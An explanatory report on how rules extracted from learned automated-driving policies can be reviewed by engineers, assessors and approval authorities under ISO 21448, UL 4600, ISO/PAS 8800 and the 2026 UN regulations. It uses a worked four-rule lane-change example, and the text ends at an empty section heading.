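# Regulator and engineer review of rule-based explanations of automated driving policies

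## Learned driving policies and the rules that describe them

Rule-based explanations of automated driving are short sets of human-readable conditions and actions that describe what a learned driving system does. Engineers produce them because many vehicles now choose their manoeuvres with neural networks, and nobody can read a network's millions of numerical parameters as instructions. Someone judging the safety of such a vehicle can study test results or a page of rules that an engineer has extracted from the network. Reviewers can dispute individual rules, but how much that helps depends on how closely the rules match the car's behaviour and on what the reviewers notice.

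An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) adds that the system must be able to do this continuously within a specific operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it is designed for. FAME's *Automated driving system (ADS)* (2024), an entry in a European glossary, reserves the term for Levels 3 to 5 of the industry's automation scale, which excludes ordinary driver assistance.

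The EU definition of the driving task covers functions on two time scales. Operational functions, such as steering to stay in lane, take milliseconds. Tactical functions, such as choosing a lane, overtaking and deciding whether a gap is big enough, take seconds. Readable rules mostly concern tactical choices, which already have everyday names. Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 84 publications and found high-level manoeuvres among the most common building blocks of interpretable planners.

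A policy is a function that maps what the system perceives to what the vehicle does next. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) uses π(s) = a for a deterministic policy, which assigns one action to each state, and π(a|s) for a stochastic policy, which assigns a probability to each action in a given state. A state here is a list of features, such as the car's speed and its distance to the vehicle ahead. Developers can train a policy by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions and receives a numerical reward, or by imitation learning, in which it copies recorded human driving. Neither method produces a written description of what the car will do in each situation.

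The policy's place in the system depends on the architecture. In a modular system, perception finds the objects and lane markings, planning picks a manoeuvre and a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. A learned planner replaces only the planning stage. An end-to-end model uses one network to go from sensor data to driving commands, though developers often keep the control stage separate. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) explains that engineers can trace faults more easily through modules, but errors in an early module carry forward and accumulate, whereas training an end-to-end network optimises every internal step for the final task.

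For rule extraction, the main difference between modular and end-to-end systems is the vocabulary available for the rules. A learned planner in a modular system receives named quantities, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead, so a rule can use the same number as the policy. An end-to-end network may receive only camera images, so the engineer has to compute the distance separately, with no assurance that anything inside the network corresponds to it. Atakishiyev and colleagues' table of visual explanation methods for end-to-end driving includes a row for translating a whole network into a more interpretable model, but they found no study to put in it. End-to-end systems are on the agenda of the UN working group on ADS for its session of 7–11 December 2026, according to the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs.

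### Trees, rule lists and formulas

All three common forms of rule use predicates, which are conditions that are true or false of a situation, such as "next lane is free". Software must compute whether a predicate is true from sensor data before a rule can use it.

In a decision tree, as defined in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), each inner node holds a predicate, typically one that compares a feature with a constant, and each leaf holds a label. Any state follows exactly one path from the root to a leaf. The paper's braking example uses two small trees. The upper tree labels a situation critical, meaning that some actions carry too much risk, when an obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away. In the lower tree, braking is the only safe action when the distance is under 5 metres. At greater distances, keeping the current speed is also safe.

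An ordered rule list is a sequence of if-then statements in which the first one that applies decides the action. In *ADRD* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a large language model wrote driving tactics with priorities, including one that works this way. When the vehicle ahead is much closer than the safe distance and the gap is closing fast, the car looks for space in the neighbouring lane, trying the left first, and changes lane if that is safe. Otherwise it uses a deceleration tactic. Every rule after the first applies only if no earlier rule did, so nobody can judge such a rule by reading it alone.

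A temporal-logic formula constrains how a drive unfolds over time. An example is

G (time to collision < 2 s → F≤0.5 s brake)

where G means "at every moment" and F≤0.5 s means "at some moment within the next half second". In words: whenever the time to collision is below two seconds, the car brakes within half a second. Rieder and colleagues use temporal logic for safety properties, such as the requirement that an agent must not reach an unsafe position within 30 steps. A formula like this leaves open what the car does the rest of the time, and very different policies can satisfy it. It is a natural way to write down a requirement, and usually an incomplete way to describe a policy.

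### What the rules describe

If a passenger asks why the car has just moved left, the answer "The vehicle ahead was 3.5 seconds away and the left lane was free" explains one decision. Kuznietsov and colleagues call that a local explanation and a description of the entire model a global one. Anyone with a description of the whole policy can explain a single action by following the tree or the list, but even a hundred local explanations don't show what the car will do in the next situation. People who must decide before the vehicle is on sale therefore need a description of the whole policy.

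Engineers can fit such rules to a trained network that continues to drive the car, in which case the rules are a surrogate for the network, or they can use the rules themselves to drive it. In a literature search that ran to 2024, Saulières counted 34 works of the surrogate kind and 54 that learn an interpretable policy directly. Decision trees account for 17 of the surrogates. The weakness of a surrogate is that it can describe the network incorrectly, and Kuznietsov and colleagues note that its faithfulness is difficult to quantify.

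*ADRD* belongs to the group in which the rules themselves control the car. The language model turns its tactics into a Python function that picks the action at every step. Engineers can draw this function as a decision tree, so the tree they read is the driving policy itself. After a crash in simulation, another component looks for the cause and proposes changes. The system has so far been run only in a simulator called highway-env.

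The trees of Rieder and colleagues fit neither description because they explain a shield. A shield is a filter that removes actions whose computed risk exceeds a set threshold, and a learned policy then chooses among the rest. An engineer can learn from the trees which actions the car may take in a situation, but not which of them it will take. Below, "extracted rules" means rules fitted to a policy after it has been learned, which may or may not match the policy.

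### Three readers

*Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) separates end users, technical staff and regulatory bodies because they need different levels of detail. A passenger may want a sentence, while a developer may want the technical terms and internal workings. Three people or bodies matter for the review of extracted rules, and each makes different decisions.

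The developer's safety engineer must decide whether the policy's behaviour is hazardous and, if so, what to change. The remedy might be more training, a narrower ODD or a fixed constraint on the policy's output. The engineer can run the policy at will, so when a rule looks odd, they can simulate the situation it describes and watch what the car does.

An independent assessor from outside the development team judges the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The role resembles that of the "system auditor". *2.8 Explainability*, by Omeiza and Kunze, defines this as someone who inspects design processes and operations for compliance with regulations and guidelines. The assessor decides whether the evidence supports the safety claim. If a safety case cites extracted rules, the assessor has to ask what evidence shows that those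 rules describe the policy.

The approval authority is the public body that grants or refuses permission to sell or operate the vehicle. Under the EU regulation, which the Commission amended in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, the authority makes spot checks to confirm that the safety argument is understandable and logical and that the system's functions implement it. It also requires tests. Even after approval, the manufacturer remains responsible for safety over the system's lifetime. A UN forum approved the first global rules for such systems in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). According to a United Nations notice of 30 July 2026, the draft UN regulation on approvals counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the contracting parties object within six months.

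### A car with four rules

Take a car on a road with two lanes in the same direction. A learned policy drives it, and an engineer has extracted four rules, in this order:

1. If the time to collision is under 2 seconds, brake hard.
2. Otherwise, if it is under 4 seconds and the next lane is free, change lane.
3. Otherwise, if it is under 4 seconds, brake gently.
4. Otherwise, keep speed.

When two vehicles travel in line at constant speeds, the time to collision is the distance between them divided by the speed at which that distance shrinks. Suppose the car travels at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) behind a lorry travelling at 15 metres per second, so the gap closes at 10 metres per second. While the lorry is at least 40 metres ahead, rule 4 applies and the car keeps its speed. Between 20 and 40 metres, the car changes lane or brakes gently, depending on the next lane. Under 20 metres, it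 brakes hard.

This seemingly sensible list can leave a hazard undetected in four places, even when every component is working. ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards of this kind.

**The wording.** Rule 2 has no condition on traffic closing from behind. If "free" means only that no vehicle is alongside, the lane counts as free when another car is 30 metres back and doing 35 metres per second. The UNECE, the UN body behind the international vehicle regulations, sets a stricter test for automated lane keeping systems in its Regulation No 157. In an ordinary lane change, the approaching driver must not have to brake harder than 3 m/s² to stay at least as far back as the changing car travels in one second. The braking starts 0.4 seconds into the manoeuvre, provided that the car's sensors had the other vehicle in full view for a second beforehand.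 With a speed difference of 10 metres per second, the necessary gap is

10 × 0.4 + 10² / (2 × 3) + 25 × 1 ≈ 46 metres.

The car behind is 16 metres too close, and rule 2 as written sends the automated car out in front of it.

The list also omits the gap to the vehicle ahead, which is easier to miss because none of the rules mentions it. If the car is 5 metres behind a van and both are travelling at 60 km/h, the gap isn't closing, so there is no time to collision and rule 4 keeps the car where it is. The same UN regulation requires a gap of 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, for a passenger car at that speed. Given a definition of "free", a reviewer could find both faults by reading the rules. Experiments with people are needed to show whether reviewers do find such faults.

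Suppose the engineer rewrites rule 2 so that "free" takes account of approaching traffic. The rule is now worded correctly, but the software that evaluates the predicate "free" may still get the answer wrong, for example by missing a motorcycle in heavy rain. Detecting no vehicle is weak evidence that the lane is empty. When the system detects nothing behind, the UNECE test assumes a vehicle just at the edge of the sensors' rearward range, travelling at 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. On a road with a limit of 130 km/h, the sensors of the car in the example would need to reach about 96 metres back before "nothing detected" could count as "free".

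Time to collision is also a computed quantity. With the lorry 35 metres ahead and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the true value is 3.5 seconds, and the car should change lane or brake gently. If perception estimates the closing speed at 8 metres per second, the computed value is nearly 4.4 seconds and the car keeps its speed. Reading the four sentences would not reveal this error, even though the rules themselves control the car. Zeng and colleagues assume inputs that are already abstracted into lane counts, positions and speeds, so their simulator results do not account for this source of error.

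The network may brake hard in nearly every case where the time to collision is under two seconds, but fail to do so when the obstacle is a stationary vehicle sticking halfway into the lane. Rule 1 then makes the car seem safer than it is. Fidelity, the share of situations in which the rules choose the same action as the policy, can be high even when the rules miss this failure. If an engineer compares the two over 100,000 recorded situations and only 500 of them involve a time to collision under two seconds, the rules could be wrong about all 500 and still score 99.5%.

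Letting the rules drive removes this problem only for someone who reads the code that runs. In *ADRD*, the language model first writes a tactic in plain language and then translates it into code, and the component that analyzes crashes has to determine whether the tactic or the translation was at fault. A reviewer who saw only the plain-language version could approve behavior that the code does not produce.

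**Situations never sampled.** An engineer extracts rules from a limited set of situations, which may not include roadworks where the two lanes merge or a driver coming the wrong way down the next lane. The rules still give an action for those situations. A decision tree sends every possible state to some leaf, and the final "otherwise" in the four-rule list covers whatever the other rules don't, so a reader can't tell from the rules whether an action is based on thousands of examples or none. A high fidelity score doesn't solve this, since it covers only the situations in the comparison. The European Commission addresses a related gap in testing by saying that the values manufacturers use for critical scenarios should cover what is reasonably foreseeable, including values that no existing database records. For extracted rules, someone similarly has to think of the wrong-way driver and run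 the policy in that situation, because the four rules don't mention it.

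## What SOTIF, UL 4600 and related standards ask of the evidence

Safety standards for automated driving set goals for the evidence and mostly leave its form to the developer. None of their published scopes, clause lists or summaries calls for human-readable rules. In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi (2026) searched three ISO standards and the AMLAS guidance document for passages that explicitly or implicitly require explanatory evidence, and notes that such standards describe outcomes rather than prescribe methods. A developer who wants extracted rules to count as evidence therefore has to show which requirement they help to meet.

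One of the three, ISO 26262, leaves little room for rule-based explanations. It covers functional safety, meaning hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction, and it assumes that the intended behaviour is safe. It would cover a brake controller failure in the four-rule car. But if the car pulls out in front of faster traffic because rule 2 lets it, nothing has malfunctioned, so the hazard falls under ISO 21448.

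### ISO 21448: hazards without a failure

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazardous behaviour caused by functional insufficiencies. The standard explicitly covers insufficiencies of AI algorithms, and its introduction lists unexpected behaviour of a decision-making algorithm among the possible causes of harm. The 2019 edition was mainly for driver assistance, and ISO extended the 2022 edition to every level of automation.

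A functional insufficiency can be an insufficiency of specification or of performance. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), the public draft of the current edition, describes the first as a specification, possibly incomplete, that leads to hazardous behaviour under certain conditions. One of its examples is a driving function that doesn't keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front. The four-rule car does this when it follows a van at 60 km/h with a gap of 5 metres, because under rule 4 it keeps its speed. If the manufacturer never specified a minimum gap, this is an insufficiency of specification.

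But suppose the specification did require a gap of 1.6 seconds and the network never learned to keep it. The behaviour on the road and the extracted rule would be the same, but the insufficiency would now be one of performance. The earlier edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), gives incomplete perception, an inadequate decision algorithm and weak actuation as examples of performance insufficiencies. A reviewer can't tell from the extracted rules alone which kind of insufficiency is present, and so can't tell whether someone needs to rewrite the specification or to retrain or constrain the network.

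The reviewer needs the specification alongside the extracted rules. The 2021 draft calls the relevant part of the specification a "driving policy", meaning the strategy and rules that define acceptable control actions for the vehicle. The term can be confusing because the draft uses it for what the car should do, while the policy that an engineer extracts rules from is a function that a network has learned. A developer who has both the specified policy and the extracted rules can compare them line by line, and every difference is a possible insufficiency. One annex to the draft has parts on how to specify a driving policy and on the implications of machine learning.

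#### Triggering conditions

An insufficiency does no harm until a specific condition of a scenario leads the system into hazardous behaviour. ISO calls this a triggering condition. The insufficiency in rule 2 is that "free" ignores traffic from behind. The triggering condition is a car 30 metres back in the next lane, closing at 10 metres per second, while the time to collision with the lorry is between 2 and 4 seconds. An engineer can find the time-to-collision range in the rule but has to think of the approaching car, because the rule doesn't mention it.

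ISO's 2019 edition describes two directions for this analysis and suggests that engineers can pursue them in parallel. They can start from a known limitation of a component and look for scenarios in which it becomes dangerous, or start from road conditions and ask which would expose a limitation. Extracted rules help with the first direction. For example, a reviewer can take rule 2 and look for scenarios in which a lane change would be wrong.

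The rules add little for the second direction, and a plain checklist does better. The 2019 edition's categories for analysing algorithms include road infrastructure, the expected behaviour of other road users and unusual driving scenarios. Its examples of unusual scenarios are a construction site, an accident, a traffic jam with an emergency corridor and driving the wrong way. Construction sites and wrong-way driving do not appear in the four rules. An engineer who goes down the list will find both without reading the rules, and can then run the policy in each.

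The current edition of ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, has one subclause on insufficiencies and triggering conditions of planning algorithms and another on verifying those algorithms. It lists technical reviews, alongside scenario tests and the deliberate injection of triggering conditions, as examples of verification and validation measures. A structured reading of extracted rules would qualify as a technical review, but the tests would still be needed.

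#### The four areas

ISO's SOTIF standard sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the developer knows about them and whether the system's behaviour in them is hazardous. The 2019 edition gives a goal for three of the areas and mentions the fourth only for completeness.

| Area | Goal | In the four-rule example | What the rules can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Known, not hazardous | Keep or enlarge | Lorry 35 metres ahead, next lane empty far back: the car changes lane | A predicted action that a test can confirm |
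| 2. Known, hazardous | Shrink to an acceptable level by technical measures | A faster car 30 metres back when rule 2 applies | A statement of when the hazard arises, and a first check on whether a fix changed the behaviour |
| 3. Unknown, hazardous | Shrink as far as acceptable effort allows | Nobody can name one: once named, it is known | Occasionally a clue, but no estimate of how many remain |
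| 4. Unknown, not hazardous | None | Any harmless situation that nobody has considered | Nothing of use |

The scenario with a faster car in the next lane belongs to Area 3 until a reviewer notices the condition missing from rule 2, which moves it to Area 2. The engineers can then change the function or restrict its use, and if the new behaviour is safe, the scenario moves to Area 1. This is the best case for rule-based evidence under ISO 21448, because the reviewer has found a hazard and the developer can show how it was handled, but it depends on the reviewer noticing the missing condition.

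Extracted rules also suit the second half of the 2019 edition's test of acceptability. A developer may accept the response to a triggering event without further changes if the probability of a hazardous event is below the validation target and there is no scenario in which a vehicle's behaviour is systematically unacceptable. ISO's example of systematically unacceptable behaviour is an emergency braking system that always brakes too hard at a particular structure. This fails the test even if the average risk across the whole fleet is low. A rule is a claim about what the car does every time its conditions hold, so a bad rule points to a systematic problem. If rule 2 is accurate, the car will pull out in front of faster traffic whenever the situation arises, and the developer can't dismiss this as a rare event.

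The other half of the test concerns frequency, and there the rules are silent. To argue that the remaining unknown hazards are acceptable, the developer needs some evidence of how often they occur. The 2019 edition suggests setting a target with a stated statistical confidence when engineers search for triggering events that nobody has yet listed. A simple calculation shows the scale of the task. Assume that hazardous events happen independently at a constant rate λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the rate is below λ after an event-free trial, the developer needs

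e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ ln 20 / λ ≈ 3 / λ.

Demonstrating a target of one event per 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 representative hours without an event, and a page of rules does not count toward that total.

Reviewers also can't rely on the rules to reveal which hazards are missing. The rules are limited by gaps in the sampled situations and by the terms they are written in. The network that fails to brake for a stationary vehicle sticking halfway into the lane has a fault that can't be expressed with "time to collision" and "next lane is free", so a reviewer could not find it by studying the four rules.

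*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) criticises industry standards more broadly, arguing that their terminology emphasises reducing the risk from specifically identified hazards and carries over assumptions from vehicles with a human supervisor. Without a driver, in an open world, many more things can go wrong than a list of identified hazards will cover. Reading rules is a way of identifying specific hazards, so the criticism applies fully to it.

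### UL 4600: the safety case and its assessor

UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that operate without human supervision, starts instead from the safety case. Underwriters Laboratories first published the standard in April 2020. In a safety case, a developer states a claim, breaks it down into narrower claims, and supports each with argument and evidence. In Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, said his company's top-level claim was that the vehicles are sufficiently safe to be on public roads. He added that nobody can pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it.

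Each clause of UL 4600 contains a requirement followed by a list of "prompt elements", which are topics or possible pitfalls for the developer to consider. In its scope statement, UL (2023) describes these lists as non-exhaustive and expects design teams to add their own items. It also considers its requirements necessary but possibly not sufficient for an acceptable safety case. The developer must consider each item and argue that the risk is acceptable, but the vehicle doesn't have to handle every one.

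A developer can often deal with a prompt by narrowing the ODD, but that creates a new obligation. In UL's example, a manufacturer may exclude snow from the ODD, but the safety case still has to cover snow that nobody forecast, perhaps by arguing that the car can stop in its lane and that this will happen rarely enough. Similarly, if the manufacturer of the four-rule car excludes roadworks, it has to argue that the car will recognise them and leave the situation safely. The rules are poor evidence for this if the engineer extracted them from ordinary traffic.

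Extracted rules could support narrower claims, such as "The car brakes hard whenever the time to collision falls below two seconds." Rule 1 expresses this claim in a form that an engineer can test, but the evidence comes from the test. UL 4600 also covers the effects of inaccurate, incomplete or biased data, including training and validation data, and of imprecise simulation models. A developer who extracts rules from simulated driving and cites them in the safety case should therefore expect to defend the simulator and the sample as well as the rules.

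#### What UL 4600 covers on machine learning

According to the summary in the OECD's catalogue entry *ANSI/UL 4600*, the standard covers the validation of any machine-learning functionality in life-critical applications and is technology neutral, meaning that the developer may choose the technology and the design process. UL 4600 sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. A developer may therefore offer an interpretable policy, a surrogate or neither, but has to argue for the choice.

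For anyone who wants to cite rules under UL 4600's machine-learning clause, both the clause's wording and the standard's edition matter. The free voting draft, UL (2019), is still a convenient way to learn how the standard is organised, and its archive record says the vast majority of its content is identical to the first edition. The second edition, of March 2022, changed the requirements for the safety case among other sections, according to UL, and the third, of March 2023, added autonomous lorries. A safety case should cite the 2023 text, which is the most recent edition according to its listing in the ANSI shop, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023).

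#### Who checks what

UL 4600 splits the checking of a safety case between two groups, which has consequences for extracted rules. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide written by a principal contributor to the standard and last updated in 2021, the development team first carries out a self-assessment, using its own experts to examine the technical substance of the case. An assessor, who must be independent but may work for the same company, then mainly audits whether the case is complete and whether each claim can be traced to the evidence meant to support it.

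A safety case might claim that the car changes lane only when the next lane is free, citing rule 2 and a report that gives the rule's fidelity as 99.5%. An auditor who checks for completeness and traceability will find every link in place. Whether "free" accounts for a car approaching from behind is a technical question, which this division leaves to the development team. That team is best placed to catch the fault, but it also built the system and may have written the definition of "free".

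An assessor may go further than an audit, and a good one probably would, but an assessor's signature under UL 4600 isn't by itself evidence that an outsider has tested the rules against the policy. The developer doesn't have to show the safety case to the public or to any third party. According to the same guide, the assessment report gives the degree of conformance to the standard but not the contents of the case. An approval authority that wants to see the rules needs its own legal power to demand them.

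### ISO/PAS 8800: assurance for the AI parts

ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* in December 2024 as a publicly available specification (PAS), a type of document it can produce faster than a full standard. The specification extends ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 to their functional insufficiencies. According to its introduction, AI has too many uses and changes too fast for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptable level of risk. The document therefore concentrates on principles for a project-specific assurance argument, the part of the safety case that deals with the AI.

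ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis for the whole vehicle, which is done under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification for automated driving systems. ISO/TS 5083 was still in preparation when ISO/PAS 8800 appeared, and an annex was planned to apply the AI guidance to automated driving. Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026), in *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, describe ISO/TS 5083 as a framework for design, verification and validation, with layered testing and monitoring after release. They recommend using ISO/TS 5083 for the engineering process together with UL 4600 for the structure of the argument.

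#### Choosing the technology and arguing for it

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, restates many of the specification's binding requirements and applies them to a camera system that detects traffic signs. One requirement is to justify that the selected AI technologies and methods are capable of meeting the safety requirements. A developer whose rules drive the car, as in *ADRD*, could make readability part of that justification, since engineers can inspect the function that chooses the action. A surrogate doesn't support the justification in this way, because the neural network still drives the car and describing it doesn't make it more capable.

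The assurance argument needs measurable targets as well as reasoning. For example, one safety requirement for the sign detector is to detect stop signs, in the right place, in 95% of the frames in which a sign lies within 80 metres. This target measures how well the system does its job, whereas fidelity measures how closely a set of rules matches the policy. Rules that match the policy in 99.5% of situations describe it well over those situations, but the policy may still be dangerous. If a safety case uses a fidelity score in place of a performance target, the assessor should reject it.

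ISO/PAS 8800 also requires identifying the parts of the input space where the AI system doesn't meet its safety requirements, and reporting them to the team responsible for the whole vehicle. This is perhaps the most natural use of extracted rules under the standard. For example, a rule might describe the system as unsafe when the time to collision is between 2 and 4 seconds, no vehicle is alongside, and a vehicle is approaching from behind in the next lane. Other engineers could then add a check on rear traffic that overrides the network. The same information would be much harder to use as a list of several thousand failed simulation runs.

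#### Verification

Hawkins lists a requirement to derive test cases using good-practice methods from ISO 26262. These include analysing the requirements, dividing inputs into classes that the system should treat alike, testing at boundary values, and guessing likely errors from experience. Rules extracted from a network supply candidate classes and boundaries that the network does not otherwise show.

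In the four-rule example, with the car closing on the lorry at 10 metres per second, the rules switch action at 20 and 40 metres. An engineer would run eight tests, placing the lorry at 19, 21, 39 and 41 metres, each with the next lane free and with it occupied. If the network brakes hard only from 17 metres, the test at 19 metres will expose the error in rule 1. The engineer would have been unlikely to find this error from the rules alone or from a random sample of motorway driving.

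The classes need more caution than the boundaries. Rule 1 puts all situations with a time to collision under two seconds into one class, but the network may treat a moving lorry and a half-protruding stationary car quite differently. One test per rule would miss that difference. Classes taken from the rules can supplement those taken from the safety requirements, but not replace them.

ISO/PAS 8800 also calls for evidence that gives confidence in the absence of unintended functionality. A reviewer might well spot a rule that nobody intended, such as a lane change triggered by the colour of the vehicle ahead. Finding no such rule is weaker evidence, because the extraction may have omitted it to keep the list short. Hawkins stresses that people outside the development team should create the verification data. It makes sense to take the same precaution when checking the rules' fidelity, by using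 situations that the engineer who extracted them did not choose.

#### Explainability and causes

ISO/PAS 8800 addresses explainability but does not make explanation an obligation. Priyadershi reads Annex D as establishing explainability as a safety-related property of AI systems. ISO marks that annex as informative in the table of contents, so it offers guidance and sets no requirements. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), the general report that ISO/PAS 8800 adapts for road vehicles, likewise lists transparency and explainability among the properties and risk factors to consider. The requirements that Hawkins sets out for technology choice, data and verification don't include explaining individual outputs or describing the model in readable form. However, Hawkins doesn't cover the whole document, and a sign detector raises fewer such questions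 than a driving policy.

Priyadershi finds firmer, binding requirements on safety analysis and links them to the cause-and-effect model for AI errors in ISO/PAS 8800. The standard lists causal Bayesian networks and counterfactual analysis among the techniques. A causal Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. Counterfactual analysis tests whether the result would have been different if one thing had changed. On this reading, a developer has to do more than describe what the system does, and the analysis should trace an error to its cause.

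Extracted rules don't do this by themselves. An engineer fits them to a record of situations and actions, so they describe which ones occurred together. Rule 2 contains the condition "next lane is free", but the network may be reacting to light traffic in general, when the next lane is usually free. The rules would then fit the record well but give the wrong cause.

The rules provide predictions that someone can test. When the time to collision is 3.5 seconds and the next lane is free, rule 2 predicts a lane change. If a car is added alongside and nothing else changes, rule 3 predicts gentle braking. If the network still changes lane, it isn't using the lane condition in the way the rule suggests, and the engineer has also found a serious hazard. If it brakes gently in this situation and in many others like it, the developer has some evidence that the lane condition affects the decision.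 That evidence comes from changing the scene and running the network, and it is much closer to what is needed for the safety analysis than a printed rule with a high fidelity score.

ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on confidence in the tools that support the AI safety lifecycle. Rule-extraction software could be one of these tools, and a bug in it could produce a reassuring list of rules for a dangerous policy. Whether the clause covers a particular extraction tool will depend on how much the safety case relies on its output.

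### How far companies apply these standards

The most direct evidence on whether companies follow ISO/PAS 8800 is a master's thesis from Gothenburg, *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026). It draws on interviews with 18 people from industry and research, 12 in a first round and 6 in a second, mainly to evaluate the thesis's proposals. Many worked in system safety or functional safety, and the first group had 21 years of experience on average.

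Some participants knew ISO/PAS 8800 well enough to discuss it, but their organisations largely lacked formal procedures for conforming to it. This is partly because no law requires companies to follow the specification, and partly because its requirements are new and likely to change, so early adopters may have to redo the work. One participant described "a chicken and egg thing" in which industry waits for a stable standard while the people writing it need experience from industry.

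Companies do claim to follow older standards, but interview participants described safety documents written after the software was finished and hazard analyses done when little could still be changed. One pointed out that a company can't produce a full safety case for each of thousands of software updates. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld conclude that the burden of verification leads many teams to take shortcuts and even to misstate their compliance.

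The study had 18 participants, of whom 11 worked in Sweden and just one in the United States, where several driverless services operate. The findings rest on participants' reports, not on observation of the development work. The study covered software-defined vehicles in general, so it gives little idea of practice at the few companies that run cars without drivers. It is still reasonable to expect that an assessor who asks for evidence under ISO/PAS 8800 in 2026 will often be the first to ask.

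Updates are a problem for extracted rules because each time the developer retrains the network, the old rules describe a policy that no longer drives the car. If the team writes its safety documents at the end of the project, the rules in the safety case may be several versions out of date by the time anyone reviews them. Extraction is at least partly automatic, so a developer could rerun it with every release and give reviewers the changes in the rules. People would still need time to read those changes, and the reading is what companies under schedule pressure are most likely to cut.

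The standards change more slowly. ISO's catalogue lists the 2022 edition of *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* as current. The unofficial guide to UL 4600 predicted an update every year or two, but no edition has replaced the one of March 2023. If the participants in the Gothenburg study are right, ISO/PAS 8800 is the most likely of these standards to change in substance. A developer who bases a case for extracted rules on its current wording should record the edition and clause, so that later reviewers can tell which requirement the developer was trying to meet.

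## What approval authorities examine

ISO 21448 and UL 4600 are voluntary, but an approval authority can keep a vehicle off the road until it has seen the evidence it requires. For automated driving, that evidence is mainly a safety case, records of how the company manages safety, test results and reports from cars already in use. As far as the public record shows, no approval authority has reviewed rules extracted from a learned driving policy, though one could have done so without outsiders knowing, because much of an approval file is confidential.

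The evidence an authority sees before the first sale depends on the legal system. Under type approval, which the EU uses, an authority checks a vehicle type before it reaches the market. Under American self-certification, manufacturers declare that their vehicles meet the safety standards. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) places the decisive evidence in the file of tests, inspections and dossiers under type approval, and in the reports that the regulator searches after sale under self-certification. Extracted rules have an obvious place in an approval file, but under self-certification a regulator would probably see them only by asking for them in an investigation.

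### The UN regulations of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle regulations, adopted two texts on automated driving systems (ADS). AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026) describes them as one technical standard with two legal pathways. Countries in a 1998 agreement write the first text, Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, into their own law and can combine it with self-certification or type approval. The second, UN Regulation No. 185, falls under a 1958 agreement in which countries that apply a regulation recognise each other's approvals, so one authority's reading of a safety case can decide approval for many countries.

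Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. Countries have six months to object, until the end of January 2027. If the regulation is adopted, it takes effect on the date of adoption, under the United Nations notice. It will not bind countries that object.

An ADS must be free from unreasonable safety risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). No single score shows that a system meets this standard. Japan's representative, who co-chairs the drafting group, told WP.29 in March that the drafts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). Approval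 therefore depends heavily on the judgement of whoever reads the file.

**The safety management system** is the manufacturer's set of procedures for finding hazards, deciding how to handle them and controlling changes over the vehicle's life. An auditor checks that the procedures exist and that people follow them. If one procedure requires engineers to extract and read the rules before every release, the auditor can confirm that they did so without learning that rule 2 of the four-rule car ignores traffic from behind. The audit could still catch rules that are out of date. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a UN text on AI in vehicle safety systems, a retrained system counts as a new version and must be validated, verified and assessed again. The same should apply to any extracted rules.

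**The safety case** has to show that the system can safely perform the whole driving task. *ADS: Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), a late amendment, also deals with the description of how the system responds to failures, for example through redundancy or by removing automated functions. A short list of rules would describe those responses well, but that description would not cover the hazard in rule 2 of the four-rule car.

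**Confirmatory testing** lets the authority check the manufacturer's results for itself. The manufacturer will already have tested the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and must document the limits of its simulation tools. Extracted rules could help the authority choose tests. Rule 2, for example, could lead it to try a lane change with faster traffic behind, which it may never test if it only repeats scenarios from the manufacturer's file.

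**In-service reporting** begins once the cars are in use. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on which simple measurements could give early warning of danger. The research used recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the gap to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Monitoring the gap could reveal the tailgating that rule 4 allows, but only after the car had tailgated people in traffic.

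#### Wording on AI and decision logic

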